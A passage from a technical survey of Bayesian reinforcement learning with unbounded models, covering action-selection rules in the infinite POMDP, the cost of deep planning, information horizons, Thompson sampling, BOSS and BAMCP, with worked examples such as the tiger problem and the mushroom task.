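- **Forward search** builds the tree of possible futures that the infinite POMDP had used until then.
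- **Epsilon-greedy** takes the action with the highest weighted average, Σₘ w(m) Qₘ(a), 90% of the time. Otherwise it acts at random.
- **Softmax** chooses every action with some probability, proportional to exp(λ Σₘ w(m) Qₘ(a)), so better actions are more likely.
- **Weighted stochastic** draws one model according to the weights at each step and takes the action that is best in that model. This is close to Thompson sampling, which usually keeps the same model for longer.
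- **Bayesian Exploration Bonus** adds a reward for trying actions in states where the agent believes it has rarely tried them, and then searches ahead.
- **Best of Sampled Set**, or BOSS, also searches ahead, but it uses the most optimistic of the sampled models.

These rules can choose different actions when the best action differs between models. In the earlier example, an agent has heard the tiger twice on the left and has two models, one with 85% accurate hearing and a weight of 0.59, the other with 60% accurate hearing and a weight of 0.41. Opening the right-hand door has a positive expected reward only in the first model. A greedy rule that averages over the models keeps listening. The weighted stochastic rule opens the door with probability 0.59. An optimistic rule relies on the first model and opens the door. If the second model's accuracy were 84% instead of 60%, all of these rules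 would open the door.

In the experiment, the rule for choosing actions made little difference for any of the learners on either problem, and the gaps between learning methods were much larger. The simple rules often did as well as the three that search ahead, which need much more computation. EM did poorly on the tiger problem with every rule.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues also report that all the rules chose the greedy action 70–80% of the time, which they take as a sign that the models often agreed. This range does not quite fit their description of epsilon-greedy, which should choose the greedy action at least 90% of the time, so either the range is loose or they defined "greedy" differently when they counted. A round of the tiger problem takes about 3.7 actions, so if a quarter of actions were non-greedy, about 65% of rounds would include at least one non-greedy action. Since the rules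 still earned about the same reward, most of these actions probably lost little reward or taught the agent enough to make up for the loss.

### Four possible explanations

Doshi-Velez and colleagues offer several explanations for the small differences among the six rules. The simplest is that the posterior is concentrated on similar models. All six rules keep an exact belief about the hidden state within each model and differ only in how they treat uncertainty about the model. If little of that uncertainty is left, the agent has little to gain by reducing it, and even a perfect plan would not do noticeably better.

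The sampler could also be making the models look more alike than they should. Doshi-Velez had found that the beam sampler tends to explore around a single good explanation of the history. The researchers restarted it several times from different points and still got models that made very similar predictions. This is evidence against the sampler being stuck but doesn't rule it out, because every restart may lead to the same easily found explanation.

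A third possibility, which Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest, is that in all the test problems, many different policies reveal enough about the world for the agent to learn a good model without planning to. All the rules, even the optimistic ones, also involve some randomness because they work with randomly sampled models.

Finally, the search may be too shallow to find any benefit in exploring. The agents took hundreds of steps to learn their models, but the search looked only a few steps ahead. The study gives the search depth as 3 in its settings and as 4 to 6 in its discussion of this result. Doshi-Velez's thesis has a similar discrepancy, with 3 in the settings and "four or five" in the discussion. Any of these depths is too shallow to reveal the benefit of an experiment that takes a hundred steps. The computation required grows exponentially with depth. At the study's discount factor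 of 0.95, a reward 100 steps away is worth only 0.6% of an immediate one, so the researchers note that a much deeper search would also need a discount factor closer to 1.

These explanations predict different results, and some of the tests would be easy to run. If the problems are forgiving, an agent that learns from purely random actions should do nearly as well in the test episodes as one that chose its own actions. If the search is too shallow, a deeper search with the same models should earn more reward. On the tiger problem, a full tree of depth 6 has 46,656 branches at its deepest level, which is manageable. Interpreting either result would also require the score of an agent that knows the true model, because if all six rules already score close to that, better exploration can gain little.

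Testing the sampler requires a case where the correct posterior is known, and Murjani and Patel (2026) provide one in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*. An agent sees a cue, left or right, and can then either wait or run to the end of a corridor. In one model the end of the corridor shows the cue again, and in the other it shows left or right at random. Waiting produces random observations in both models, so an agent that always waits will never learn which model is true. Murjani and Patel proved that in any such case the odds between the two models stay equal to the prior odds, however much data the agent collects. If the prior odds are even, ten independent samples would all be the same model only about 0.2% of the time, so a sampler that regularly returned ten copies of one model would be getting stuck.

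The same work includes deliberately difficult problems. In one, a corridor of d rooms, the only informative experiment is to walk to the far end and then probe. An agent that chooses randomly between walking and probing does this with a probability of roughly 1 in 2ᵈ. Murjani and Patel found that a search needs d steps to find this experiment. In a corridor of depth 8, running it five times changed the odds between the two models by a factor of about 1,000, while five runs of random actions changed them by a factor of about 1.15 on average.

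On Murjani and Patel's four small problems, where the informative sequence was only two to four steps long, planned experiments did no better than random actions. This resembles what Doshi-Velez and colleagues found on tiger and gridworld, and it supports the idea that Doshi-Velez and colleagues' test problems were forgiving. The support is limited because Murjani and Patel's agent only had to decide between two models that it already had in full, and those models have the iDMM's deterministic links, not hidden states. Running the six rules on corridors of increasing depth would be a more direct test. If the problems caused the small differences, the rules' performance should differ more as the corridor gets longer, and forward search should lose its advantage once the corridor is longer than the search depth.

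Doshi-Velez and colleagues also suspect that the prior limits the value of exploration. Dirichlet priors are smooth, so they tend to produce models that differ only slightly from one another, and an agent learns little by telling such models apart. A prior that favored a few sharply different models might make exploration more worthwhile. Doshi-Velez replaced the Dirichlet process in the infinite POMDP with a Pitman–Yor process, to favor transitions with one likely destination and several unlikely ones. The rewards did not change significantly, and in some tests they were lower.

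## Why planning with these models stays shallow

Doshi-Velez and colleagues suspected that their six rules for choosing actions earned similar rewards partly because the search ended too soon to show the value of learning. A deeper search could test this, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with depth. Each branch also takes a lot of computation when the rules of the world and its number of states are unknown.

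### Branches and discounting

Each extra step of lookahead multiplies the branches of a full tree by the number of actions times the number of observations, which is 4 × 16 = 64 in gridworld. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe the same exponential growth for problems with visible states, where a full search is feasible only over a very short horizon. In gridworld, sampling three observations per action instead of covering all 16 reduces the factor to 4 × 3 = 12.

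| Search depth | Branches in the full tree | Branches with three sampled observations | Share of discounted reward still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 12 | 95% |
| 3 | 262,144 | 1,728 | 86% |
| 6 | 69 billion | 3 million | 74% |
| 14 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 49% |
| 90 | 4 × 10¹⁶² | 1.3 × 10⁹⁷ | 1% |

The last column assumes a discount factor of 0.95, as in the experiments, and an equal reward at every step. A search of depth 3 then covers 14% of the total discounted reward, and doubling the depth raises this only to 26%. The agent has to estimate the rest. Faster computers help little, because a thousandfold increase in speed adds fewer than three steps to the sampled tree.

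The agents took hundreds of steps to learn a model, far more than any feasible planning depth. At γ = 0.95, a reward 250 steps away is worth less than three millionths of an immediate one. For half of the discounted reward to come after step 250, γ would have to be about 0.997. The share of discounted reward still to come would then take about 1,660 steps to fall to 1%, compared with 90 at γ = 0.95. A discount factor that makes long experiments worthwhile thus also lengthens the planning problem.

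A discount factor of 0.95 also suits the benchmark poorly. Doshi-Velez and colleagues scored their agents in test episodes after up to 7,500 steps of learning, but an agent with this discount factor gives almost no weight to rewards that far away. Even exact Bayes-adaptive planning might therefore have explored too little to get the best final score.

### The work at each node

After every imagined action and observation, the infinite POMDP updates the weights of its ten models and each model's belief about the hidden state. In 2009 it inferred about seven states in gridworld, or eight counting the catch-all state. Updating one belief over eight states takes about 64 multiplications, so each node of the search tree takes about 640. With three sampled observations per action, a tree of depth 3 has 1,884 nodes and needs 1.2 million multiplications. Depth 6 needs 2 billion, which a modern processor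 can do in about a second. A single decision at depth 14 needs 9 × 10¹⁷, which would take nearly three years at ten billion a second.

These updates are fast only because the ten models stay fixed throughout the search. When the states are visible and their number is known, an agent can also update its knowledge of the rules exactly, by adding 1 to a count. With an unknown number of hidden states, it would have to sample new models at every node. In the later experiments, each refresh of the ten models took about 150 sweeps of the beam sampler through the agent's history. Repeating this at 1,884 nodes would take about 280,000 sweeps per decision. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) identifies inference at every node as the obstacle for earlier search methods in large problems, and its algorithm avoids this inference by sampling models only at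 the root of the tree.

Doshi-Velez's agent avoids the extra computation by reusing its ten models throughout the tree, but this limits how much learning the search can simulate. Identifying the true model among ten equally likely ones provides log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, and the simulated agent can learn no more than that about the rules, however deep the search goes. A much deeper search would therefore need more models too, and each one adds computation at every node.

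The models also cannot gain states during the search, so every new state the agent imagines entering stays part of the catch-all state. Deeper searches reach this state more often. If the agent has a 5% chance of entering an unseen state at each step, an imagined path reaches one within three steps 14% of the time and within 14 steps 51% of the time. Much of a deep search would therefore cover futures that the model describes only by averages. Doshi-Velez left planning for unbounded state spaces to future work.

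### Optimism at the end of the tree

The infinite POMDP's formula for the leaves of the search tree assumes that the agent will know the true model after one more step. As a result, the planner can undervalue an experiment even when the whole experiment fits inside the tree.

Suppose a robot can open a safe by radio with one of two codes, which are equally likely to be right. The right code gives a reward of 10, the wrong one gives −100, and either ends the task. A note with the right code lies five steps away. Each step toward it gives a reward of −1, and waiting gives 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, walking to the note and then opening the safe has a value of −4.5 + 7.7 = 3.2, while waiting forever has a value of 0.

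A planner that searches three steps ahead and then applies the formula values waiting at 10 × 0.95⁴ = 8.1, because the formula assumes the robot will then learn the code without making the trip. The robot therefore waits, and since nothing has changed at the next step, it waits again. A search of depth 6 covers the whole trip but still values waiting at 7.0. Walking looks better only from depth 22, where discounting brings the value of waiting below 3.2, the value of walking.

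The opposite assumption is that the agent learns nothing after the end of the tree. Waiting is then worth 0, and a search of depth 5 is enough to find the trip. For problems with visible states, *EUBRL* (2025) describes a related shortcut, the mean MDP, as simple and effective. The agent averages its possible models into one and keeps its belief fixed while it plans. This errs in the other direction, because it ignores the value of learning.

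### How hard POMDP planning is in general

Planning in a POMDP can be hard even when the model is fully known. The best action may depend on the whole history of actions and observations, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) describe this "curse of history" in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* and note that just writing down the best policy could take exponential space.

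Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would yield polynomial-time methods for every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the problem's size, however long it takes. It includes every problem in P, the class solvable in polynomial time, and most researchers believe it also contains much harder ones.

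Finding a nearly optimal policy can also be hard. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) proved that, unless P equals PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a fixed fraction of the best one for every POMDP. These are worst-case results, and they stress that existing algorithms are fast and nearly optimal on many problems.

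If the problem never ends and the agent discounts its rewards, it is undecidable whether some policy's value reaches a given threshold, meaning no algorithm can answer that question for every POMDP. This matters less in practice because an algorithm can still approximate the best value. At γ = 0.95, ignoring everything after 90 steps misjudges it by at most about 1% of the largest possible total, and looking further ahead reduces the error. With enough steps, the algorithm can tell whether the threshold is reachable unless the best value equals it exactly, in which case even a tiny error leaves the answer uncertain.

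Golowich and colleagues proved that planning is easier when different beliefs predict sufficiently different observations. They assume that the predictions differ by at least a fixed fraction c of the difference between the beliefs. For listening in the tiger problem, c is 0.7. Under this assumption, if two agents start with different beliefs and see the same observations, their beliefs converge exponentially fast on average. An agent can therefore plan using only its recent history, and planning time grows more slowly than exponentially, though still faster than any polynomial.

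The guarantee is still far from practical for a problem like gridworld. With 25 states and c = 0.5, the bound on the remaining disagreement is 25 × (1 − c⁴)ᵗ, which takes 86 steps to fall below 0.1. A window that long has 64⁸⁶ possible contents. The true disagreement may shrink much faster, but that does not follow from the theorem.

The condition also requires at least as many possible observations as states. Otherwise, two different beliefs can predict exactly the same observations. Among the twelve benchmark problems of Doshi-Velez and colleagues, only the tiger problem has enough observations. An infinite POMDP has unlimited states but a finite list of observations and rewards, so it can never satisfy the condition.

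Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree by simulating random futures, mostly along the promising branches. Until recently, its best-known version for POMDPs was guaranteed to make good decisions only as the number of simulations went to infinity. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (Kong and Indelman, 2026) changes the rule that sends simulations to less-explored branches and proves bounds for a finite number of simulations. The error shrinks at best in proportion to 1/√n for n simulations, so ten times the accuracy takes at least a hundred times as many simulations. The result for discrete problems requires a known model in which every possible observation has at least some minimum probability, which limits the number of branches. Models drawn from a Dirichlet prior have no such minimum, since their probabilities can be arbitrarily close to zero.

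### The information horizon

When an agent has to learn the rules, the difficulty of planning also depends on how long it takes until there is nothing left to learn. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh, 2022) uses this time to measure the difficulty of problems with visible states. The paper assumes that the agent has a finite list Θ of candidate models, one of which is true. The agent's uncertainty is the entropy of its belief over this list, which is zero only when one model has all the probability.

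The information horizon of a policy is the first time step at which the entropy is zero in every situation that the policy could have led to. The information horizon I of the problem is the largest information horizon of any policy. If some policy can leave the agent uncertain until the end, I is infinite. Even one bad policy that avoids all evidence makes I infinite, so Arumugam and Singh suggest considering a smaller class of policies in such cases.

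Once the agent has reached the information horizon, it faces an ordinary MDP with known rules. A planner can therefore solve each candidate MDP separately and plan over beliefs only up to step I. Standard planning over H steps takes time proportional to

|X| |A| |S| |Θ| H

where |X| is the number of hyperstates, the combinations of a state and a belief. Using the information horizon reduces this to

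|Θ| |S| |A| (|X| I + |S| (H − I))

With 25 states, 4 actions and ten candidate models whose probabilities are rounded to tenths, there are 92,378 possible beliefs and about 2.3 million hyperstates. For H = 90 and I = 10, the number of operations falls ninefold, from 208 billion to 23 billion, but the number of hyperstates is still the largest factor in the total.

To reduce that number, Arumugam and Singh propose *epistemic state abstraction*, which rounds each belief to a point on a coarser grid. The grid always includes the beliefs that are certain of one model, so that learning can still end. No belief is further than δ from a grid point, where distance is the largest difference in the probabilities that two beliefs give to any event. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rounded problem misjudges the value at step h by at most

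2δ(H − h)(H − h + 1)

The error grows with the square of the remaining time because each step adds at most 4δ times the reward still available afterward. An agent that acts on the rounded values loses at most 4δ(H − h)(H − h + 1)² compared with the best policy. For H = 90, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1, out of a possible reward of 90, requires δ of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷. With only two candidate models, a grid this fine has about 1.4 million points, and the number grows exponentially with the number of models.

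A coarse grid can shorten the information horizon. In one of Arumugam and Singh's examples, an agent has three steps to learn which of two actions is more likely to move a counter. One action moves it with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. No result completely rules out either model, so the information horizon is infinite. If the only grid points are 0, 0.5 and 1, the first step moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2, which round to 1 and 0. The agent then becomes certain after one step, and it is wrong one time in five. Here δ is 0.25 and the error bound is 3, the largest total reward possible in three steps, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

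Rounding can also prevent learning. If an agent has 20 equally likely models and each step rules out only one, the first step moves its belief by a distance of 0.05. On a coarse enough grid, the belief rounds back to its starting value after every step. This is a concern for agents that learn gradually over hundreds of steps.

Arumugam and Singh acknowledge that a designer must supply the information horizon in advance and will seldom know it. They suggest trying longer and longer horizons, and note that many sampling-based planners implicitly assume a very short one. The infinite POMDP, with a tree of depth 3 and the formula at its end, likewise plans as if all uncertainty about the model will be gone by the fifth time step.

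### An unlimited number of candidate models

Extending Arumugam and Singh's reasoning suggests that the information horizon is always infinite under a Dirichlet-process prior, though they do not discuss Dirichlet processes.

They point out that an ordinary Dirichlet prior already breaks their assumption, because it allows infinitely many values for each probability. The uncertainty in a continuous belief has to be measured with differential entropy, which has no lower limit and so no finite value that means "certain". If an agent knows only that its hearing accuracy lies between 0.5 and 1, the differential entropy of its belief is −1 bit, and each halving of that range lowers it by another bit.

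If the number of states were fixed, rounding every probability to the nearest percent would leave a finite list of possible models, but a Dirichlet-process prior sets no limit on the number of states. For every model that fits the agent's history, there is another that also contains a state too rare to have appeared yet. In a Chinese restaurant process with α = 1, customer 7,501 starts a new table with probability 1/7,501, and about 2.3 more tables should appear by customer 75,000. With more experience this probability shrinks but never reaches zero, so no policy removes all the uncertainty.

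The infinite POMDP samples ten models, which satisfies the assumption of a finite list but violates the assumption that the true model is on it. If the models' probabilities are continuous, the chance that any of the ten is exactly right is zero. An agent that simulates enough experience to single out one of them becomes certain of a false model.

In practice, an agent only needs to learn until the same actions are best under all the remaining plausible models, which may happen early even when the information horizon is infinite. A state that appears once in 7,500 steps has about a 0.3% chance of appearing in the next 20, so ignoring it has little effect on expected reward unless it brings a very large reward or loss. Arumugam and Singh suggest a similar approach, in which the agent compresses its belief into a finite summary and accounts for the information it loses.

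### When a shallow search is enough

*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines the *effective planning window* of an MDP as the smallest number of steps W such that a planner can ignore all rewards after W steps and still act optimally. The same idea can be applied to beliefs. In the tiger problem, a planner that considers only the next reward opens a door when it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. With 85% accurate hearing, it reaches that level after hearing the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, and opening a door at that point is the optimal policy. The window is therefore one step, which may help explain why all six rules did about equally well on that problem once the agent had a good model.

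The result depends on the details of the problem. If hearing is only 65% accurate, the one-step planner opens a door at a margin of four, although waiting for a larger margin would bring more reward in the long run. Looking further ahead can also make decisions worse if the planner has no good estimate of later rewards. With 85% accuracy and γ = 0.95, a planner that counts only the next two rewards waits for a margin of three. Opening a door moves the tiger, so the planner counts the penalty for listening again but not the rewards of later rounds.

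A shallow search also suffices when the agent heavily discounts future rewards. At γ = 0.5, less than 1% of the discounted reward comes after the first seven steps. At the other extreme, *Better Optimism By Bayes* gives the example of bandit problems with γ close to 1, where the exact solution is hard to compute but many simple rules do almost as well. Deep search matters most when an experiment takes several steps to reveal anything, as in the robot's trip to fetch the code. The paper leaves open which classes of problems benefit from full Bayes-adaptive planning, and notes that earlier uses of nonparametric models in control had focused on modeling the data rather than on planning.

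## Thompson sampling and tree search with unbounded models, 2009–2026

Many agents plan with one or more models sampled from the posterior, as in Thompson sampling, instead of searching deeply over what they might learn later. This works well with nonparametric priors because the samplers for those priors already produce complete models.

### Acting on sampled models

An agent that uses Thompson sampling has to decide how long to keep each model. Asmuth, Li and colleagues (2012) warn in *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent may keep switching between exploration plans without finishing any if it draws new models too often, and that it leaves new information unused if it draws them too rarely.

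In *Better Optimism By Bayes*, Arthur Guez, David Silver and Peter Dayan give an extreme case of switching models too often. A corridor has 2x + 1 cells and a reward at one end, and the agent starts in the middle. It knows everything except which end has the reward, and it can find out only by reaching an end. If it draws a new model at every step, it is equally likely to move left or right each time and needs x² steps on average to reach an end, while an agent that keeps to one direction needs x.

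Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL), which Ian Osband, Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proposed in 2013, keeps one sampled model for a whole episode, so an agent searching a corridor for a reward walks straight to one end. But PSRL doesn't account for how long each experiment takes. Suppose a reward of 1 is equally likely to be at either end, and the agent starts one step from the left end and 99 steps from the right. With γ = 0.95, checking the left end first has an expected discounted reward of 0.48. Under PSRL, the agent goes right first half the time, because half the sampled models put the reward there, so its expected discounted reward is only 0.24.

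Best of Sampled Set (BOSS), introduced by Asmuth and colleagues in 2009, draws K models at once and merges them. The merged model has K × A actions in each state, one for each pairing of a sampled model with one of the world's A actions, so the planner can choose the sampled version of an action with the highest value. The merged model is at least as optimistic as the best of the K samples, and the optimism is greatest where the samples disagree, so the agent explores the parts of the world it knows least. BOSS draws a new set of models each time the agent has tried some action in some state B times.

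Asmuth and colleagues proved that, with high probability, BOSS acts almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps. The proof requires enough samples for at least one to be as favorable as the true model. For a single state and a 10% chance of failure, their formula gives 59 samples, but they used five in their experiments.

The test world was a chain of five states. One action moves the agent along the chain and earns 10 at the far end. The other sends it back to the start and earns 2. With probability 0.2, the two actions swap effects. The agents differed in how much they knew about this probability. The table shows the average total reward over the first 1,000 steps. The best policy earns 3,677.

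| Method | One slip probability for everything | One for each action | Separate probabilities for every state and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEETLE, which plans over beliefs | 3,650 | 3,648 | 1,754 |
| Acting on the average model | 3,642 | 3,257 | 3,078 |
| BOSS | 3,657 | 3,651 | 3,003 |

Exploration mattered in the middle column, where BOSS and BEETLE both earned about 390 more than the agent that acted on its average model. With the least prior knowledge, BEETLE could not finish its planning and fell far behind. BOSS did better than BEETLE but earned no more than the average-model agent. Malcolm Strens's Bayesian DP, an older method that samples one model at a time, earned 3,158.

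Optimism can lose reward when exploring is harmful. Suppose an agent is offered a gamble once and can refuse it for a reward of 0 or accept it and get +1 or −3 with equal probability. Accepting loses 1 on average. Thompson sampling accepts half the time, so it loses 0.5 on average. BOSS with five samples accepts unless all five show the loss, so it accepts 31 times in 32 and loses 0.97 on average. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* reports the same pattern in experiments with a later variant of BOSS, which explored too much and earned less when it used more samples. The variant, by Pablo Castro and Doina Precup, sets the number of samples based on the posterior variance, and Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that it ran faster and earned more than the original.

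Asmuth and colleagues also paired BOSS with a Chinese restaurant process. In their model the agent sees which state it is in, but it does not know which states behave alike. The prior sorts the states into clusters, and all the states in a cluster share one set of outcome probabilities:

- κ ~ CRP(α). This assigns each state s to a cluster κ(s).
- θ ~ Dirichlet(η) for each cluster. These are the cluster's outcome probabilities.
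- The outcomes of actions in state s follow the probabilities of cluster κ(s).

Outcomes are defined relative to the current state, such as "moved along the chain" or "went back to the start", since otherwise no two states would behave alike. In a two-cluster version of the chain, states 1, 3 and 5 follow one pattern and states 2 and 4 follow roughly the reverse. After ten tries of an action in each state, an agent that has found the clusters can estimate the first pattern from 30 tries and the second from 20, instead of five patterns from ten tries each. The number of clusters is not fixed in advance, but the designer still has to list the states and the kinds of outcome.

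### Guarantees for Thompson sampling

Despite these failures, Thompson sampling has strong guarantees on regret. Regret is the difference between the reward of an agent that knows the true model and the learner's reward, summed over time without discounting. A long walk to the wrong end of a corridor is a one-off loss that matters less as the episodes go on. With discounting, early losses weigh the most, which is why *Better Optimism By Bayes* calls discounted reward the more severe objective.

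Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, settled how good PSRL is when the states are visible and finite in number. Up to constants and logarithms, its regret after N episodes of H steps, averaged over worlds drawn from the prior, is at most

√(SAH³N) + S²AH²

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. No algorithm can improve on the first term for every prior by more than logarithmic factors. The proof starts from the fact that, given the agent's history, the true model and the sampled one have the same probability distribution. On average, the best possible reward in the sampled model therefore equals the best possible reward in the true one. The agent's regret is then the gap between what its policy would earn in the sampled model and what it earns in reality, and this gap closes as the agent gathers data about the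 states it visits.

Goo and Hong's theorem holds for any prior, while the sharpest earlier bounds relied on assumptions such as an independent Dirichlet prior for each row of the transition matrix. A hierarchical Dirichlet process breaks that assumption because its rows share one set of weights. The theorem covers such a prior if the designer caps the number of states and the agent can see them. Without a cap the bound is infinite, and even with one it takes many episodes to become informative. With 25 states, 4 actions and episodes of 75 steps, the bound's first term falls below the largest possible loss only after about 7,500 episodes, and the second after about 190,000.

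Adler and Subramanian (2024), in *Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, proved a regret bound for infinitely many visible states. Their main application is queues, where a state lists the queue lengths and each length can be any whole number. After T steps, the regret of their version of Thompson sampling is at most of the order d·hᵈ·√(|A|T), ignoring logarithms and several constants, where d is the number of queues, |A| is the number of actions, and h limits how much the total length can grow in one step. The number of states does not appear in the bound because the queues are stable. The longest queue up to time T is of order log T, so the agent visits a finite set of states that grows very slowly.

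The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The cost of a state grows without limit as the queues lengthen, but no faster than a polynomial.
- Each action can lead to only finitely many next states, none of them more than h longer in total.
- The policy that is best for any one candidate model keeps the queues stable under every other candidate, at a rate with a common bound.
- The lowest achievable average cost has a common upper limit.

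The third assumption is the most demanding. An agent that overestimates the speed of its servers could adopt a policy under which the queues grow forever, and it would then never return to the states where it could correct its estimate. Adler and Subramanian exclude this in their examples by considering only servers whose combined speed exceeds the arrival rate by a fixed margin. The algorithm also keeps each sampled policy until the system is empty, and only then draws a new model. It needs a way to look up the best policy for any sampled model. In one of their two examples, that policy is known exactly and uses the slower of two servers only when the number of jobs passes a threshold. For the other, they searched for the best policy of a given form. In 2,000 simulated runs of each example, regret grew more slowly than time, and it was higher when arrivals were more frequent.

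These queues have infinitely many states, but the agent knows the list in advance and has only two numbers to learn, the speeds of the servers. Every job that finishes, in any state, gives information about the same two numbers. The theorem does not cover Dirichlet-process priors, under which each new state has its own unknown probabilities. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) gives sublinear regret bounds for unbounded continuous states, but does not cover that case either. It uses a Gaussian process, which links what the agent learns about one state to neighboring states.

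### Sampling at the root of the tree

Root sampling lets a search account for what the agent will learn without drawing a new model at every node. Silver and Joel Veness introduced it in 2010 in POMCP, a search method for POMDPs with known rules. Guez, Silver and Dayan extended it to unknown rules in 2012 with Bayes-Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning (BAMCP), which runs K simulations from the agent's current situation to choose each action.

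1. Draw one complete model from the posterior, given everything the agent has really experienced. (POMCP draws a hidden state from the current belief instead.)
2. Go down the tree of simulated histories. At a node with history h, take the action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c√(log N(h) / N(h, a)), where Q is the average return of that action in earlier simulations, N counts visits and c is a constant. The second term favors actions that earlier simulations have seldom tried.
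3. After each action, draw the next state from the sampled model and move to the matching node.
4. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add a node for it. Then play on with a simple default policy until the discount factor makes further rewards negligible.
5. Add up the discounted rewards and use the total to update the averages of every action taken on the way down.

After K simulations, the agent takes the action with the highest average return at the root. The search accounts for learning without applying Bayes' rule at any simulated step, because simulations reach each node more often under models that make that node's history more likely.

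Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.9 in model A and 0.3 in model B, and the agent finds the two models equally likely. Of 1,000 simulations that try the action, about 500 use A and 500 use B. About 450 of the first group and 150 of the second reach the node for "success", so about three quarters of the simulations at that node use model A. This matches the posterior probability of A under Bayes' rule, 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. The nodes below filter the models further in the same way.

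The proof of this equivalence requires that the action chosen at a node not depend on the sampled model. If each simulation took the best action for its own model, as a Thompson sampler does, the actions would also affect which models reach each node, and the mixture there would be wrong.

A search that samples at every node needs one posterior sample and one belief update per simulated step, or 500,000 of each for 10,000 simulations of 50 steps. Root sampling needs 10,000 samples and only the belief update that the agent already makes after its last real observation. This reduction matters most for rich priors, where drawing each sample takes a run of Gibbs sampling. With 10,000 different models, the simulated agent can also learn more, since identifying one of them provides up to 13 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for the ten fixed models of the infinite POMDP. The limit is lower deep in the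 tree, where a node that only three simulations have reached has a belief made up of three models.

BAMCP also samples lazily, drawing each transition probability when a simulation first needs it instead of drawing a complete model at the start. In a maze with 264 states, this made the search 35 times faster. With unlimited simulations BAMCP converges to the Bayes-optimal action, but the 2012 work gives no guarantee for a finite number. It earned the most reward on each of four standard problems, with γ = 0.95 and at most 1.5 seconds of planning per step.

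| Method | Double loop (9 states) | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 grid | Maze (264 states) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965 |
| Variant of BOSS | 371.5 | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671 |
| Forward search with value bounds (BFS3) | 382.2 | 66 | 10.4 | 241 |
| Exploration bonus (BEB) | 386 | 67.5 | 10 | 185 |

The margins are large only on the two bigger problems. The rival methods had the advantage of being tuned separately for each problem, while BAMCP used the same exploration constant throughout. BFS3 did badly in the maze because its upper bounds on value stay too high until the tree is as deep as the first reward. BAMCP needs only one simulation that happens to reach the reward, and later simulations then concentrate on that path.

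### An infinite grid

Guez, Silver and Dayan also tested BAMCP on an infinite grid. Each column i has a hidden quality pᵢ, each row j has a hidden quality qⱼ, and cell (i, j) contains a reward of 1 with probability pᵢqⱼ. The agent sees its position, moves freely in four directions, and can collect each reward only once. Column qualities came from Beta(1, 2), with a mean of 1/3, and row qualities from Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 2/3.

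The agent can use rewards to learn about cells it has not visited. Before any evidence, a cell has a 22% chance of a reward. After finding one, the agent should give the other cells in that column a 33% chance and the other cells in that row 25%, because good columns are rarer and a reward is stronger evidence of one. After finding nothing, it should prefer the other cells in the row, which have a 21% chance, to those in the column, which have 19%. An agent with the two priors swapped would make the opposite choices.

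Methods that solve a whole sampled model cannot be applied directly, because each sample contains infinitely many cells. Methods that update beliefs at every node would have to run approximate inference there, because the row and column qualities are entangled and have no simple posterior. BAMCP runs this inference only at the root and samples only the rows and columns that a simulation reaches. In 50 random grids, with five runs of 200 steps each and γ = 0.97, it earned more reward with more planning time, and more with the correct prior than with the swapped one.

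The number of states is unlimited here, and the agent takes its own future learning into account when it plans. But it knows the map and can see its position, so it never has to infer how many states there are or which one it is in.

### Edible mushrooms

The 2014 experiments moved closer to the Dirichlet process. They used 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms from 23 species, each with 22 attributes such as color and odor, and 51.8% of the mushrooms were edible. At each turn the agent saw the attributes of a random mushroom and either ate it or ignored it. Eating an edible mushroom earned 5, eating a poisonous one lost 15, and ignoring one earned nothing. Eating at random therefore lost an average of 4.6 per mushroom, and eating had a positive expected immediate reward only if the agent was more than 75% sure the mushroom was edible. The discount factor was 0.97, and each run lasted 150 steps,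 enough to learn the labels of at most 75 mushrooms.

The agent modeled the mushrooms with a Chinese-restaurant-process mixture, in which each mushroom belongs to a hidden cluster with its own distribution over every attribute and over edibility. The agent also inferred the concentration parameter. The real mushrooms were not generated by such a process, which made the test more demanding.

Starting with no data, BAMCP earned a positive return on average over 50 runs. This beats never eating a mushroom, which earns exactly 0, even though the agent can learn only by risking a loss of 15. Thompson sampling with the same model did worse. When both agents started with 5 or 15 labeled mushrooms, Thompson sampling improved a great deal but still trailed BAMCP. Keeping each sample for 33 steps, as PSRL does, made Thompson sampling even worse, because the agent reacted more slowly to what it ate.

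The researchers suspected that Thompson sampling was over-optimistic, and the way it samples supports this. Each sampled model specifies whether the current mushroom is edible, so the Thompson sampler eats with a probability equal to its belief that the mushroom is safe. If it is 60% sure, it eats 60% of the time, although eating at that confidence loses 3 on average. BAMCP may also eat when it is 60% sure, but only if it estimates that the information is worth the loss.

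The model mattered as well as the planner. Thompson sampling earned less with logistic regression, which predicts edibility directly from the attributes, than with the mixture. The mixture can form clusters from the attributes alone, so it learns even from mushrooms that the agent ignores.

### Bandits with hidden clusters

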